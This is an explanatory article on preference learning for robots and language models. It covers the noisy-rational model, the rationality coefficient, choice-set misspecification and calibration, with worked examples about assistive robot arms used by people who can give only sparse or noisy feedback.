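# Preference learning for people who can only give sparse or noisy feedback

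## How machines infer preferences from feedback and what they assume about errors

Preference learning is a family of methods that computers use to infer what a person wants from their actions, choices, ratings, comments or bodily signals. Engineers use it when nobody can write the goal down as a rule. Robots use it to learn how to move around people, and developers of language models use it to train their systems on human judgements of which answer is better. Every such method includes a model of the person, which assumes how often and in what way the person errs. This assumption matters most when feedback is scarce or unreliable, for instance because paralysis leaves someone with only a breath-operated switch, or because a written question is hard to read.

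### A robot arm and a mug of coffee

Suppose a robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a table to someone working at a laptop. One user wants the mug kept well away from them, while another, who cannot reach far, wants it to pass close by. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a task of this kind. The robot measures four things about any path: its distance from the laptop, its height above the table, its distance from the person and how upright the mug stays. It multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results to get a reward function, a numerical score that stands for what the person wants. The robot does not know the weights, so it learns the person's preference by estimating them.

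A person can demonstrate what they want by guiding or steering a robot arm along a good path. Or the robot can show two paths and ask which the person prefers, a method called pairwise comparison. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats both as choices from a set of options. A comparison has two options, while a demonstration is a choice among all the paths the person could have shown, so it can rule out many more candidate reward functions at once. Switching the robot off also counts as a choice, since the person could have let it run.

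Demonstrations can take more physical effort than comparisons, though. Merker and colleagues compared workload questionnaires from two groups of twelve people. Those who guided a robot arm by hand rated the physical demand at 31.7 on average, against 3.8 for those who answered comparisons. The difference in overall workload was smaller and not statistically significant.

To turn responses into weights, many systems use Bayesian updating. The robot starts with a prior, a set of probabilities over candidate reward functions before any feedback arrives. After each response it raises the probability of the candidates that made the response likely and lowers the rest:

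P(r | c) = P(c | r) × P(r) / P(c)

Here r is a candidate reward function and c is the response the person chose. P(r) is the prior, and P(c | r) is the probability that someone whose wishes match r would choose c. P(c) is the probability of c averaged over all candidates, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. These then serve as the prior for the next response. Most of the difficulty is in specifying P(c | r), because it is a theory of human behaviour.

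### The noisy-rational model

If people never made mistakes, a single comparison would eliminate every reward function that ranks the two paths the other way round. People do make mistakes, and the usual way to allow for them is the noisy-rational model, also called the Boltzmann model. It assumes that people usually pick the better option and that errors become rarer the more an error would cost. For a comparison between A and B:

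P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

P(A over B) is the probability that the person picks A, r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two options by the person's own standard, and exp is the exponential function. When the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises towards 100% as A's advantage grows, at a rate set by the rationality coefficient β. The person answers at random when β is 0 and almost always picks the better option when β is very large.

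The name is a little misleading, because a low β need not reflect poor reasoning or unsettled wishes. Someone who knows what they want will still produce a low β if the switch misfires or the two paths look alike on a small screen.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work often leaves β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixes one value for every type of feedback. Researchers can also fit β to a particular person. With β at 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) examines as a foundation of preference training for language models, so the same mathematics applies to robot arms and chatbots.

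A worked example shows how much β matters. Ines and Paul both want the mug to take the wide path, and for both of them it beats the close path by exactly 1 unit of reward. Ines has a β of 2 and Paul has a β of 0.2. The formula gives:

- Ines picks the wide path with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88%.
- Paul picks the wide path with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)), or 55%.

If the robot asks the same question three times and goes with the majority, it gets Ines's preference right about 96% of the time and Paul's about 57% of the time. To reach 95% for Paul on this one preference about the mug, it needs about 270 answers, which take 45 minutes at ten seconds each.

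Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that the number of answers needed to tell which option a person prefers grows in proportion to 1/(β²δ²), where δ is the size of the reward difference and β is how sharply the person's choices track it. If β falls to a tenth, a robot needs roughly a hundred times as many answers. Large differences in β between people are plausible, since it varied sixfold across participants in a dataset of perceptual judgements that Xing analysed.

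### How feedback can be limited

A person may answer accurately but tire after five questions, leaving the robot with too few answers to move its probabilities far from the prior. What the robot does then depends mostly on the designer's starting assumptions or on data from other people.

Random error, by contrast, has no consistent direction, so it averages out over enough answers, as Paul's does over 270. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested this on a large scale, with noise that changed 33.6% of 300,000 comparison labels. The results still followed the trend predicted by the theory, though with a slightly looser fit, and the paper suggests that noisy labels need more samples before the noise averages out. A company with a large pool of raters can afford to collect those samples, but this is a poor remedy for a single user who finds each answer tiring.

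Systematic error pushes answers in the same direction every time, so collecting more answers does not remove it. Xing represents this bias as a term added to β(r_A − r_B), for a default tendency such as favouring whichever option comes first. Suppose both users have a bias of 0.5 towards the option on the left of the screen, and the robot always puts the close path there. Ines still picks the wide path 82% of the time, but Paul's rate of picking it drops from 55% to 43%, and after 270 answers the majority is wrong about 99% of the time. Paul's signal is too weak to overcome the bias. Swapping the two sides at random would cancel this particular bias, but one caused by a stiff wrist or a drifting joystick is harder to fix.

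A robot that mistakes a systematic error for a random one can do worse than a robot that ignores the person's behaviour and keeps its prior. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) demonstrated this by simulating people with known biases, such as short-sightedness and undue optimism, because nobody can directly observe a real person's true reward function. With the correct model of the bias, the robot sometimes learned more than it could from a perfectly rational person. In the paper's driving example, a rational driver behaves the same whether or not they like speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed reveals that preference by starting an ill-judged overtaking manoeuvre.

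Finally, some people cannot give certain responses at all. Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, recruited eight people with spinal cord injuries to operate a robot arm through three devices. One participant could not use the joystick because they had no upper-limb control, and another could not use the head-operated switches because they needed a neck brace. A robot cannot infer a preference from the absence of a response that the person had no means of giving. If it wrongly includes that response in the choice set, the responses it assumes were available, it makes the error analysed in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021).

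### What input devices let a person express

*Freedom to Choose* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists ways that people with upper-body motor impairments operate machines, including touch, joysticks, voice, eye and head movements, mouth-operated devices and brain signals. For steering a robot, the most important properties of an input method are how many dimensions the user controls at once and whether the user can vary the strength of a command or only turn it on and off.

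Nejati Javaremi and Argall used a joystick that gives graded control in three dimensions. They also used two devices that give control in only one. The head array, a set of switches operated with the head, gives on/off control, and the sip-and-puff switch, a straw-like device that responds to inhaling and exhaling, gives graded control. A robot hand moves in six dimensions, three of position and three of rotation, so the user of a one-dimensional device must switch between six control modes and move the hand along one dimension at a time. A joystick user might steer the hand in a smooth curve around a person's shoulder, but the user of a one-dimensional device has to go around it in a series of straight segments.

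In the sip-and-puff set-up that *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (2020) describes, the user moves the robot and changes modes with four commands: a hard sip, a soft sip, a hard puff and a soft puff. Unintended commands are common because breath is hard to regulate, especially with fatigue, stress or saliva in the straw. Yet a sip-and-puff switch is often the only device that people with severe motor impairments can use. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) still names sip-and-puff systems and mouth-operated joysticks as the common choices for people with quadriplegia. One likely reason is that newer alternatives can be cumbersome and need repeated calibration, as *Intuitive sequence matching algorithm applied to a sip-and-puff control interface* (2020) points out.

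Words can convey things that steering cannot, such as reasons and exceptions, but they may come slowly. People who type by looking at letters on a screen usually manage fewer than 10 words a minute, compared with up to 190 in speech (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024, *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users*). Each keystroke takes time and tires the eyes. Scanning, in which the user waits for a display to reach the wanted item and then presses a switch, is slower still, at around two words a minute according to the review *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC) Advances*. At that speed, "not so close when the cup is full" takes about four minutes.

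A brain-computer interface, or BCI, turns recorded brain activity into commands or feedback, and performance varies widely. *Advancements in the application of brain-computer interfaces based on different paradigms* reports that among devices that read signals from outside the skull, some transmit slowly, others tire the eyes and others require long training. Implanted devices can perform far better. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that progressively paralyses the body, who has 256 electrodes in the speech area of his motor cortex. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and communicated at an average of 56 words a minute. He is one person with an experimental implant, but his results show that BCI users do not always give a weak signal.

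Written questionnaires need no special hardware, but they also limit what people can express. After each task, Nejati Javaremi and Argall asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "The robot was easy for me to operate." Respondents can only rate their agreement with a statement someone else wrote, and cannot object that it misses the point. The format works only if they can read the statement and place a feeling on a numbered scale.

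### Uncertainty or a different preference?

The central question is whether a method treats a limited signal as uncertainty about what the person wants or as a different preference. The noisy-rational model allows either interpretation because choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward difference. Paul, with a β of 0.2 and a reward difference of 1, picks the wide path 55% of the time. Someone with a β of 2 and a difference of 0.1, who barely cares which path the mug takes, would pick it equally often. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) gives the general result that scaling the rewards and the noise by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged.

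If the robot assumes the usual β of 1, then given enough answers it will conclude that the wide path is worth 0.2 units to Paul, when it is actually worth 1. If the designer has separately set the time saved by the close path at 0.5 units, the robot will take the close path, against Paul's wishes. Xing describes this as confusing a comparison that is hard because the options are similar in value with one that is hard because the difference is hidden from the person judging.

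If Paul is equally unreliable on every question, all his reward differences shrink by the same factor, so his priorities keep their relative sizes. Uneven reliability is worse because it can put options in the wrong order. In Xing's three-option example, the person judges B against C ten times as sharply as A against C. A is better than B, and most answers for each pair favour the better option, but the fitted scores still place B above A. Someone who can judge distance but not tilt on a screen might produce data like this.

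Assuming too high a β instead makes the robot overconfident. Suppose it assumes Paul's β is 2 and asks him three questions. The majority of his answers will favor the wrong path about 43% of the time. When that happens, a robot that started from even odds between a 1-unit preference for the wide path and a 1-unit preference for the close one will give the wrong conclusion a probability of at least 88%.

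This doesn't mean that the model of the person has to be perfect. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny flaw in the model can produce an enormous error in the inferred reward, but their proof relies on a flaw chosen to do the most damage. Under a smoothness condition that many natural biases satisfy, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. A more accurate model of how Paul answers should then lower the limit on the robot's expected error about what he wants.

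A robot can also treat weak evidence as a gap in its knowledge. The robot that Merker and colleagues designed looks for aspects of the task that a person demonstrated inconsistently. If distance from the person is one of them, the robot discards what it had inferred about distance and asks comparison questions about it. In simulation, this method outperformed the standard one by an average of 13.0% after five questions. But if the robot mistakes a well-taught aspect for a poorly taught one, it discards good evidence and has to ask for it again.

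## Teaching a robot arm with a joystick when you cannot show what you want

A person can consistently demonstrate behavior they don't want. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone who uses a joystick to teach an assistive robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. The arm has many joints to coordinate, and the best this user can do is stop the cup from turning over completely, so some coffee spills every time. A robot that assumes the user chose each demonstration from all possible paths will learn to spill coffee too. More demonstrations don't help, because the error is systematic.

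Joysticks still cause this kind of trouble on current hardware. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to teach an arm three tasks by guiding it by hand, using a joystick and making hand gestures. Joystick users had to split each movement into separate commands for shifting and turning the robot's hand. This hardly mattered for picking up a peg, which needs little turning. The robot succeeded in 99.2% of its attempts to replay the joystick demonstrations, against 88.0% for hand guiding. For wrapping a cable around a fixture, the joystick's success rate fell to 53.1%, slightly below the 58.1% for hand guiding, and a demonstration took 65 seconds on average instead of 24. Most failures were handling errors, such as a slipped grasp or a badly aligned probe, and few came from misunderstanding the goal. Hand guiding was the easiest method overall,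 but it requires a user who can physically move the arm.

### The choice set in the formula

To interpret a spill, the robot needs some idea of what else the user could have done. The noisy-rational formula for comparing two options extends to a choice set of any size:

P(c | r) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

Here c is the demonstrated path, and the sum in the denominator runs over every path c′ in the choice set. A demonstration is strong evidence for r only if it scores well under r compared with the other paths in the choice set. Changing the choice set can therefore change the conclusion, even when the demonstration stays the same. Standard methods include every path the robot could physically follow.

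Suppose Ruth wants the robot to keep her coffee upright but can only produce two paths, one that spills 75% of it and one that spills 100%. The robot assumes she could have spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. It considers two candidate reward functions, "upright" (minus the fraction spilled) and "spilling" (plus the fraction spilled). It starts with even odds between them and a β of 4. Ruth then demonstrates the 75% path.

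- Under "upright", the numerator is exp(−3), or 0.050, and the denominator is exp(0) + exp(−1) + exp(−2) + exp(−3) + exp(−4), or 1.571. The probability of the demonstration is 3.2%.
- Under "spilling", the numerator is exp(3), or 20.1, and the denominator is exp(0) + exp(1) + exp(2) + exp(3) + exp(4), or 85.8. The probability is 23.4%.

The demonstration is 7.4 times as likely if Ruth likes spilling coffee, so the robot assigns that hypothesis a probability of 88%. Each repetition multiplies the odds by 7.4 again, which raises the probability to 99.8% after three demonstrations.

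With the correct choice set of 75% and 100%, the same demonstration has a 73% probability under "upright" and 27% under "spilling". The robot now assigns a 73% probability to Ruth wanting the cup upright, and three such demonstrations raise this to 95%.

Lowering β makes the robot allow for more mistakes, but with the wrong choice set this only slows its progress towards the wrong conclusion. With a β of 1, the robot still assigns a 62% probability to Ruth liking spills after one demonstration, and it reaches 99.8% after twelve demonstrations instead of three. The odds in favour of "spilling" after one demonstration are exp(β/2), which is greater than 1 for every positive β. A low β accounts for frequent errors, but not for Ruth's errors always spilling more coffee than she would like.

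### Assuming too much ability or too little

No robot will know a user's choice set exactly, so Jonnavittula and Losey ask which way it is safer to err. Their proofs cover a simplified case in which the user always picks the best available path (an infinite β), the robot's assumed set includes the path the user showed, and no two paths earn the same reward. Under these assumptions, a candidate reward function either explains a demonstration completely or is ruled out.

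A robot that overestimates the user's ability may compare the demonstration with a better path that the user could not produce. It then rules out the true reward function, because it assumes that a user with that reward function would have chosen the better path. In the worst case, the robot becomes certain of the wrong reward function.

A robot that underestimates the user's ability can't make this mistake in the simplified case. The best of all the paths the user can produce is also the best of any smaller set that includes it, so the robot doesn't rule out the true reward function. In the worst case, the robot assumes the demonstration was the only path the user could produce. Every candidate reward function then explains the demonstration equally well, and the robot learns nothing. For Ruth, this would leave the robot at its prior of 50%, which is much better than being 88% sure of the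 wrong answer.

Waiting for the user to reveal the choice set over time can be slow, because people who are teaching a robot try to show what they want and have no reason to show everything they can do. Jonnavittula and Losey consider a user with a β of 5 who can either tilt the cup or flip it over. They calculate that even after 50 demonstrations, there is at most a 29% chance that the user has flipped it.

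### Generating alternatives from the demonstration

Their algorithm instead builds the choice set from the user's own demonstrations. It assumes that the user could also have produced paths that are similar to these or simpler, and it generates three kinds:

- **Noisier paths** are small random deformations of the demonstration, as if the user had pushed the joystick slightly the wrong way.
- **Sparser paths** stay close to the demonstration but need less input from the user.
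- **Steadier paths** also stay close, but the user changes the joystick command less.

To find a sparser path, the algorithm searches for the sequence of joystick commands U that minimises

‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ‖U‖₁²

where ξ is the demonstrated path and g(U) is the path that the commands would produce. The first term penalises distance from the demonstration, and the second penalises the total amount of input. The designer sets λ to balance the two. For a steadier path, the second term becomes λ times the sum of squared changes from one command to the next.

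Keeping a cup level takes many small corrections, so a path with fewer corrections will usually spill more. Compared with these alternatives, Ruth's 75% path looks like an attempt to avoid spilling the coffee.

The method depends on the alternatives being worse by the user's own standard. If random deformation of Ruth's path produces one alternative that spills 50% and another that spills 100%, her demonstration has a probability of 24% under both candidate reward functions, and the robot learns nothing. Noise that falls evenly on both sides of a demonstration cancels out in this example, so the robot has to learn from the paths that take less effort.

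In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey later applied a related idea to several kinds of feedback. They train a neural network to score a person's input higher than nearby altered versions of it. The input can be a full demonstration or a push that corrects part of the robot's movement, and the network can also learn from a ranking of paths. The designer doesn't need to list in advance what the person might care about.

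### The study with ten students

Jonnavittula and Losey first tested their algorithm on simulated users in four environments. In one, the user had to steer three race cars through an obstacle course but could control only one at a time. Robots that assumed the user had unlimited ability were overconfident compared with a robot given the true choice set. Robots that used the new algorithm were more cautious and learned what the simulated user wanted.

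They then recruited ten students, with an average age of 22, to operate a robot arm with seven joints using a joystick with two axes. No disabled users took part. The researchers created the limitations themselves by building a different difficulty into each task:

- To drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle, the robot had to rotate around the obstacle, but participants could control only the position of its hand.
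- To stack a marker, participants had to place it precisely while the researchers added random noise to the robot's motion.
- To carry coffee upright, participants had to move the cup across the table, but the researchers had linked the controls so that moving the cup also tilted it.

Each participant gave three to five demonstrations per task. The researchers compared three ways of learning from them: a standard Bayesian method that assumes the person could have shown any path, a method that considers only noisy alternatives, and their own algorithm. They measured the error in the learned reward weights and the regret, which is the reward lost by following the robot's learned path instead of the best one.

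The standard method reproduced what participants had shown, including the parts they did not intend. Noisy alternatives alone did not reveal the intended goal. The full algorithm estimated the reward weights more accurately than the other two methods and produced nearly optimal paths with lower regret. Participants also rated it higher than both baselines when asked whether the robot had learned their objective and whether they would trust it, and these differences were statistically significant.

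This is good evidence that the algorithm can infer what people want despite an imposed limitation. It is weaker evidence about how often the algorithm would wrongly attribute intended behaviour to such a limitation. In all three tasks the participants wanted something better than they could show, so a robot that assumed this was bound to look good. A harder test would have included people who tilted the cup on purpose.

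### Which missing options do the damage

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan give almost the opposite advice, which is to err towards assuming a large choice set. One of their examples is a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper packet will conclude that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

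They sorted errors by how the robot's assumed choice set compared with the person's real one, and by whether the person could produce the best option in either set. They then simulated people giving demonstrations in four grid worlds, where a path to a goal could cross lava, with 24 trials for each class of error. Regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the correct choice set, so negative regret means the error helped.

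| Class | Can the person show the best option? | The robot's assumed choice set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Omits some real options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds options the person lacks | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Omits some and adds others | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds options the person lacks | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Omits some and adds others | 2.059 |

When the person can show the best option, the errors do little harm on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if the person would give the same demonstration from either set and errors in both directions are equally likely. This is reassuring for skilled users, but it doesn't help Ruth because she can't produce the best path.

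The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did not change what the robot did. B3's average is high because of a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. Such cases can occur when the person's demonstration is the worst option on the robot's list. In one example, the simulated person wanted a short path with little lava but had only two poor paths to choose from, and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contained shorter paths with less lava and nothing worse than the demonstration, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long paths and plenty of lava. When the list also included the person's other path, the robot learned that they disliked lava and was wrong only about length.

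Ruth's original case belongs to B2, because the robot adds three paths that she can't produce. Suppose a designer removes the 100% path because they think nobody would ever empty the whole cup. Her case then moves to B3. Her demonstration becomes the worst path on the list, and the robot's belief that she likes spilling rises from 88% to 95%.

This helps to reconcile the two recommendations, because the content of a choice set matters more than its size. A large set is useful when it includes worse outcomes that the person managed to avoid, and harmful when it includes better ones that were out of reach. Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm tries to include the worse outcomes and leave out the unreachable ones.

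The same distinction may explain a disagreement about confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that overestimating a user's ability never makes a robot less confident than it should be, but in the grid worlds, robots that only added options tended to be underconfident. The proof assumes a user who never makes a random error. Without that assumption, extra options can raise or lower the robot's confidence. If the robot adds the 50% path to Ruth's two real options, its confidence that she wants the cup upright falls from 73% to 50%. If it adds the 0% and 25% paths as well, it becomes 88% sure of the opposite.

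### When the spill is deliberate

Omar can hold a cup level, but he tips out 75% of its contents to water a plant. A robot that assumes he could have spilled any amount becomes 88% sure that he likes spilling, which is close enough to the truth. If the robot instead assumes he could only have spilled 75% or 100%, it becomes 73% sure that he wants the cup upright. It reaches the same conclusion about Ruth, because she gave the same demonstration.

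So a robot that underestimates a user's ability can end up worse off than if it had learned nothing. Jonnavittula and Losey's guarantee doesn't apply to Omar, because it requires his true reward function to be one of the candidates. He wants to pour out exactly 75%, and the robot's only candidates are "as little as possible" and "as much as possible". The guarantee also requires a user who makes no random errors. Someone who wants the cup emptied and can produce all five paths will still show the 75% path 23% of the time if their β is 4. From that demonstration, the same robot would again lean towards "upright".

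Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a robot usually can't infer, from behaviour alone, both what someone wants and how their behaviour departs from it, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes. A designer must either assume how the behaviour departs from what the person wants or learn it from other data. *Supervised Reward Inference* learns it from examples of behaviour for which the true reward is known. Those examples have to come from people who behave like the user, though, so for Ruth they would need to come from people with similar limitations.

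Designers also have to decide how much error to allow for in a demonstration. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) makes this an explicit setting. The robot considers every action within a chosen radius of the one the person demonstrated, and learns the simplest consistent behaviour that stays within those limits. Twenty people used a joystick to teach a robot arm air hockey, sometimes missing the puck. The robot trained this way hit the puck more often than one that copied them. But if the radius is much larger than the person's errors, the robot smooths away details they meant to show and can perform worse than plain copying. The method also suits scattered slips better than Ruth's problem, because a cup that tilts the same way every time is already a simple, consistent pattern.

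### Getting evidence that a demonstration cannot provide

Some limitations make a person less efficient but don't stop them from reaching the goal. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, used a joystick that moves a robot arm along one axis at a time. Their robot learns which positions are closer to the goal, then searches for its own way there. On a real arm, it picked up and placed an object in 12 seconds, while a robot that copied the demonstrations took 100. However, the method assumes that the demonstrator arrives at the correct goal. Ruth only partly meets this condition, because her cup reaches the right place with most of the coffee gone.

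The robot could instead ask about the feature it is unsure about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own β, so the model can treat a person as reliable about height but unreliable about distance. As in *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot looks for features that the person demonstrated inconsistently. But instead of asking comparison questions, it names the doubtful feature and requests new demonstrations that take it into account.

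In a study with twelve people, these requests improved the learned behaviour by 0.021 on a normalised reward scale. Requests without an explanation made it worse by 0.018, and letting people watch the robot's current behaviour first made it worse by 0.016. The gain is small, and the robot in the study always named the right feature. Being told which feature matters also helps people who overlooked it more than people who can't control it. Ruth already knows that the cup is tilting, and it will tilt again in her next demonstration. Because she spills the same amount each time, the robot might not flag the tilt as doubtful.

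Another approach is to estimate the person's limits first. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a simulated robot watch another robot carry an object with a partner. The observer is given the goal but not the movements the other robot cannot make. It estimates the limits that best explain how both partners moved, then uses that estimate to help the limited robot with a new task. Across three carrying tasks, it performed nearly as well as a helper that was given the true limits.

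That experiment had no human participants, but the same logic could apply to Ruth. If she practised with an empty cup and the agreed goal was to keep it as level as possible, the robot could attribute any remaining tilt to her control of the arm. It could then estimate which movements she can make and use those as her choice set when she teaches it something new. The robot would need to update this estimate if her control changed, for instance when she was tired.

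Pairwise comparisons avoid much of the difficulty because the robot supplies both options and so has the full choice set. It can show Ruth one path that spills nothing and another that spills 75%, even though she could never steer the first one herself. With a β of 4, she will pick the dry path 95% of the time. If one demonstration had led the robot to assign an 88% probability to her liking spills, that answer would lead it to assign a 73% probability to her wanting the cup upright. After three misread demonstrations, it would need three such answers to raise that probability to 95%. These figures assume that the robot has measured how reliably Ruth answers.

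## Measuring how error-prone a person is before learning from them

A robot can measure how reliably someone answers by asking questions whose right answers it already has. Ghosal and colleagues do this by assigning people preferences. In their experiments, a dot moves across a grid of 100 coloured squares, and each of the four colours adds or subtracts a set number of points. The person sees these values and gives feedback as if they were their own preferences. The robot is also given the point values, so it can calculate how many points each mistake lost and choose the β that makes the person's responses most probable.

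For a comparison between two options with a known difference in reward, this means turning the noisy-rational formula around:

β = ln(p / (1 − p)) / (r_A − r_B)

Here p is the share of answers that favour the better option, A, and ln is the natural logarithm. When one path is 1 unit better than another, Paul, from the mug example, picks it 55% of the time, so his β is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. The robot can then use this value to interpret his answers about things he actually cares about.

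### Simulations and a study with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues first simulated people who gave demonstrations, answered comparisons or chose when to stop the robot. For each kind of feedback, the robot fitted β to 20 responses, five for each of four known sets of points. It then learned a new set of points from five more responses, choosing from 1,000 candidates. The researchers measured regret on a scale where 0 means the robot moves as well as if it knew the points, and 1 means it does no better than moving at random.

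When the simulated people were very unreliable, the calibrated robot did much better than one that assumed a β of 1, and about as well as one that knew the true β. When they were more reliable than a β of 1 implies, assuming a β of 1 hurt the robot's performance only slightly.

The researchers then recruited seven people aged 21 to 58 and made demonstrations hard. The dot moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction if the person didn't press a key in time. Comparisons were easy, because participants could study two drawn paths for as long as they liked. Everyone gave 25 demonstrations and then 25 comparisons, covering five sets of points, in about 45 minutes. To test the robot on one set, the researchers fitted β to the responses for the other four.

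Calibration significantly improved what the robot learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was clearest when the robot could also choose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001). Seven people is a small sample, but the set-up resembles assistive control in that the participants knew what they wanted and the controls made it hard to do.

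### Trusting someone too much or too little

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues explain this by bounding the probability of a mistake. If a person's choice earns g less reward than the best option, its probability under their true reward function is at most exp(−βg). When g is 1, this limit is 82% if the robot assumes a β of 0.2, but only 0.7% if it assumes a β of 5. A robot that overestimates β can therefore almost rule out the true reward function after one mistake.

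Suppose 80% of earlier users wanted the mug to take the wide path, and the robot uses this as its prior for Paul. He wants the wide path too, but there is a 45% chance that his first answer favours the close one. If that happens and the robot assumes a β of 2, its probability that he wants the wide path drops from 80% to 35%, and it takes the wrong path. If it assumes his true β of 0.2, the probability only drops to 77%. (As before, the candidates are a 1-unit preference for either path.)

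The researchers conclude that designers who can't estimate β accurately should err on the low side. That advice is sound if the robot initially considers the candidate preferences equally likely, as their argument assumes. A low β then slows learning but doesn't point it in the wrong direction, at least when the candidates are two opposite preferences of equal strength.

With a strong prior, though, assuming a low β can keep the robot from learning unusual preferences. Nadia wants the close path, like 20% of earlier users, and answers with a β of 2. If the robot assumes the correct β, a single answer raises its probability that she wants the close path to 65%. If it assumes a β of 0.2, she has to give seven consistent answers before that probability passes 50%. If she tires after five, the robot will keep treating her like the majority. A designer who assumes that disabled users are unreliable,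 and builds the prior from other people's data, could make this mistake with many of them.

### When comparisons teach more than demonstrations

Demonstrations can rule out more candidates than comparisons can, but they convey almost nothing if the person has little control. Suppose a robot is learning whether Paul likes the mug carried high or low. He can demonstrate one high path, one low path and eight at medium height. He values the high path at 1, the low path at −1 and the others at 0.

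With a β of 0.2, 80% of his demonstrations will be at medium height, and the robot can't learn from these whether he prefers high or low. Asking him to compare the high path with the low path removes the eight medium-height paths from the choice. He will pick the high path only 60% of the time, but the robot learns something from every answer. With a β of 5, about 95% of his demonstrations will be the high path.

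Demonstrations have their own advantage when the robot doesn't know which feature matters. A skilled person who cares only about distance will show this in a demonstration, whereas asking them to compare high and low wastes a question. In a small mathematical example with both effects, Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative when β was below about 1, and demonstrations when it was above.

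This helps explain why calibration was most useful when the robot could choose its questions. In one simulation, people had a β of 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. Choosing questions with the right values was particularly important there, because a robot that assumed a β of 1 for everything undervalued the comparisons. The usual practice of starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons can therefore waste effort on the feedback a person finds hardest to give.

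### Fitting β when the errors are systematic

Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β often helps with systematic error, even though the noisy-rational model describes random error. In their simulations, fitting β reduced regret both for short-sighted people, who neglect later rewards, and for people who focus on the most intense moment of an experience. When simulated people had both biases, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 for a robot with the correct model of both biases.

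One reason is that calibration can make the robot cautious when a person's errors are systematic. Because of his bias of 0.5 towards the option on the left, Paul picks the better path only 43% of the time if it is always on the right during calibration. The best-fitting β (excluding negative values) is then 0, so the robot ignores his answers and keeps its prior. A robot that assumed a β of 1 would instead become increasingly sure of the wrong preference.

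The simulations fit this explanation. For short-sighted demonstrators, lowering the default β from 1 to 0.5 brought the uncalibrated robot closer to the calibrated one, and raising it to 5 widened the gap. So some of the benefit of calibration comes just from trusting people less. Fitting β didn't help with overly optimistic demonstrators, for whom the best value varied more from one set of points to another. A β measured on one task helps little if the person's bias affects the next task differently.

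Chan and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about some of the same biases. In one of their examples, a simulated person crosses a grid with holes in it and can head for a nearby reward or a more distant one. The person plans only four steps ahead, so they notice only the nearby reward and go there. A robot that assumes noisy rationality infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more to them than the nearby one, even if they would greatly prefer it.

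Two differences in method help reconcile the studies. Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 for the noisy-rational robot in their main comparison, which made it very confident. They also scored the robot on the probability it gave to the true reward function, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, whereas regret counts only mistakes that change what the robot does. A lower β would have reduced the error in the grid without correcting it, because the person's path would still be evidence for the nearby reward. Correcting the error requires a model of short-sightedness, but that model can be rough. In many of the simulations, a robot given the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

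### How much damage a small modelling error can do

Hong and colleagues describe a worst case in which a tiny flaw in the robot's model of a person causes an enormous error, but it requires very odd behaviour. One such person would pick a number between 0 and 1, usually near their favourite, and would behave just as the model predicts unless their favourite was almost 0. In that case, they would be enormously more likely than the model predicts to pick a number extremely close to 0.7. That range is so narrow that their overall behaviour would barely change. But if the robot saw them pick a number in that range, it would infer a favourite near 0.7 when the truth was near 0.

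The researchers prove that for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, one can construct a hypothetical person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, yet for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. In practice, a person's deviations from the model are unlikely to occur exactly where the data fall.

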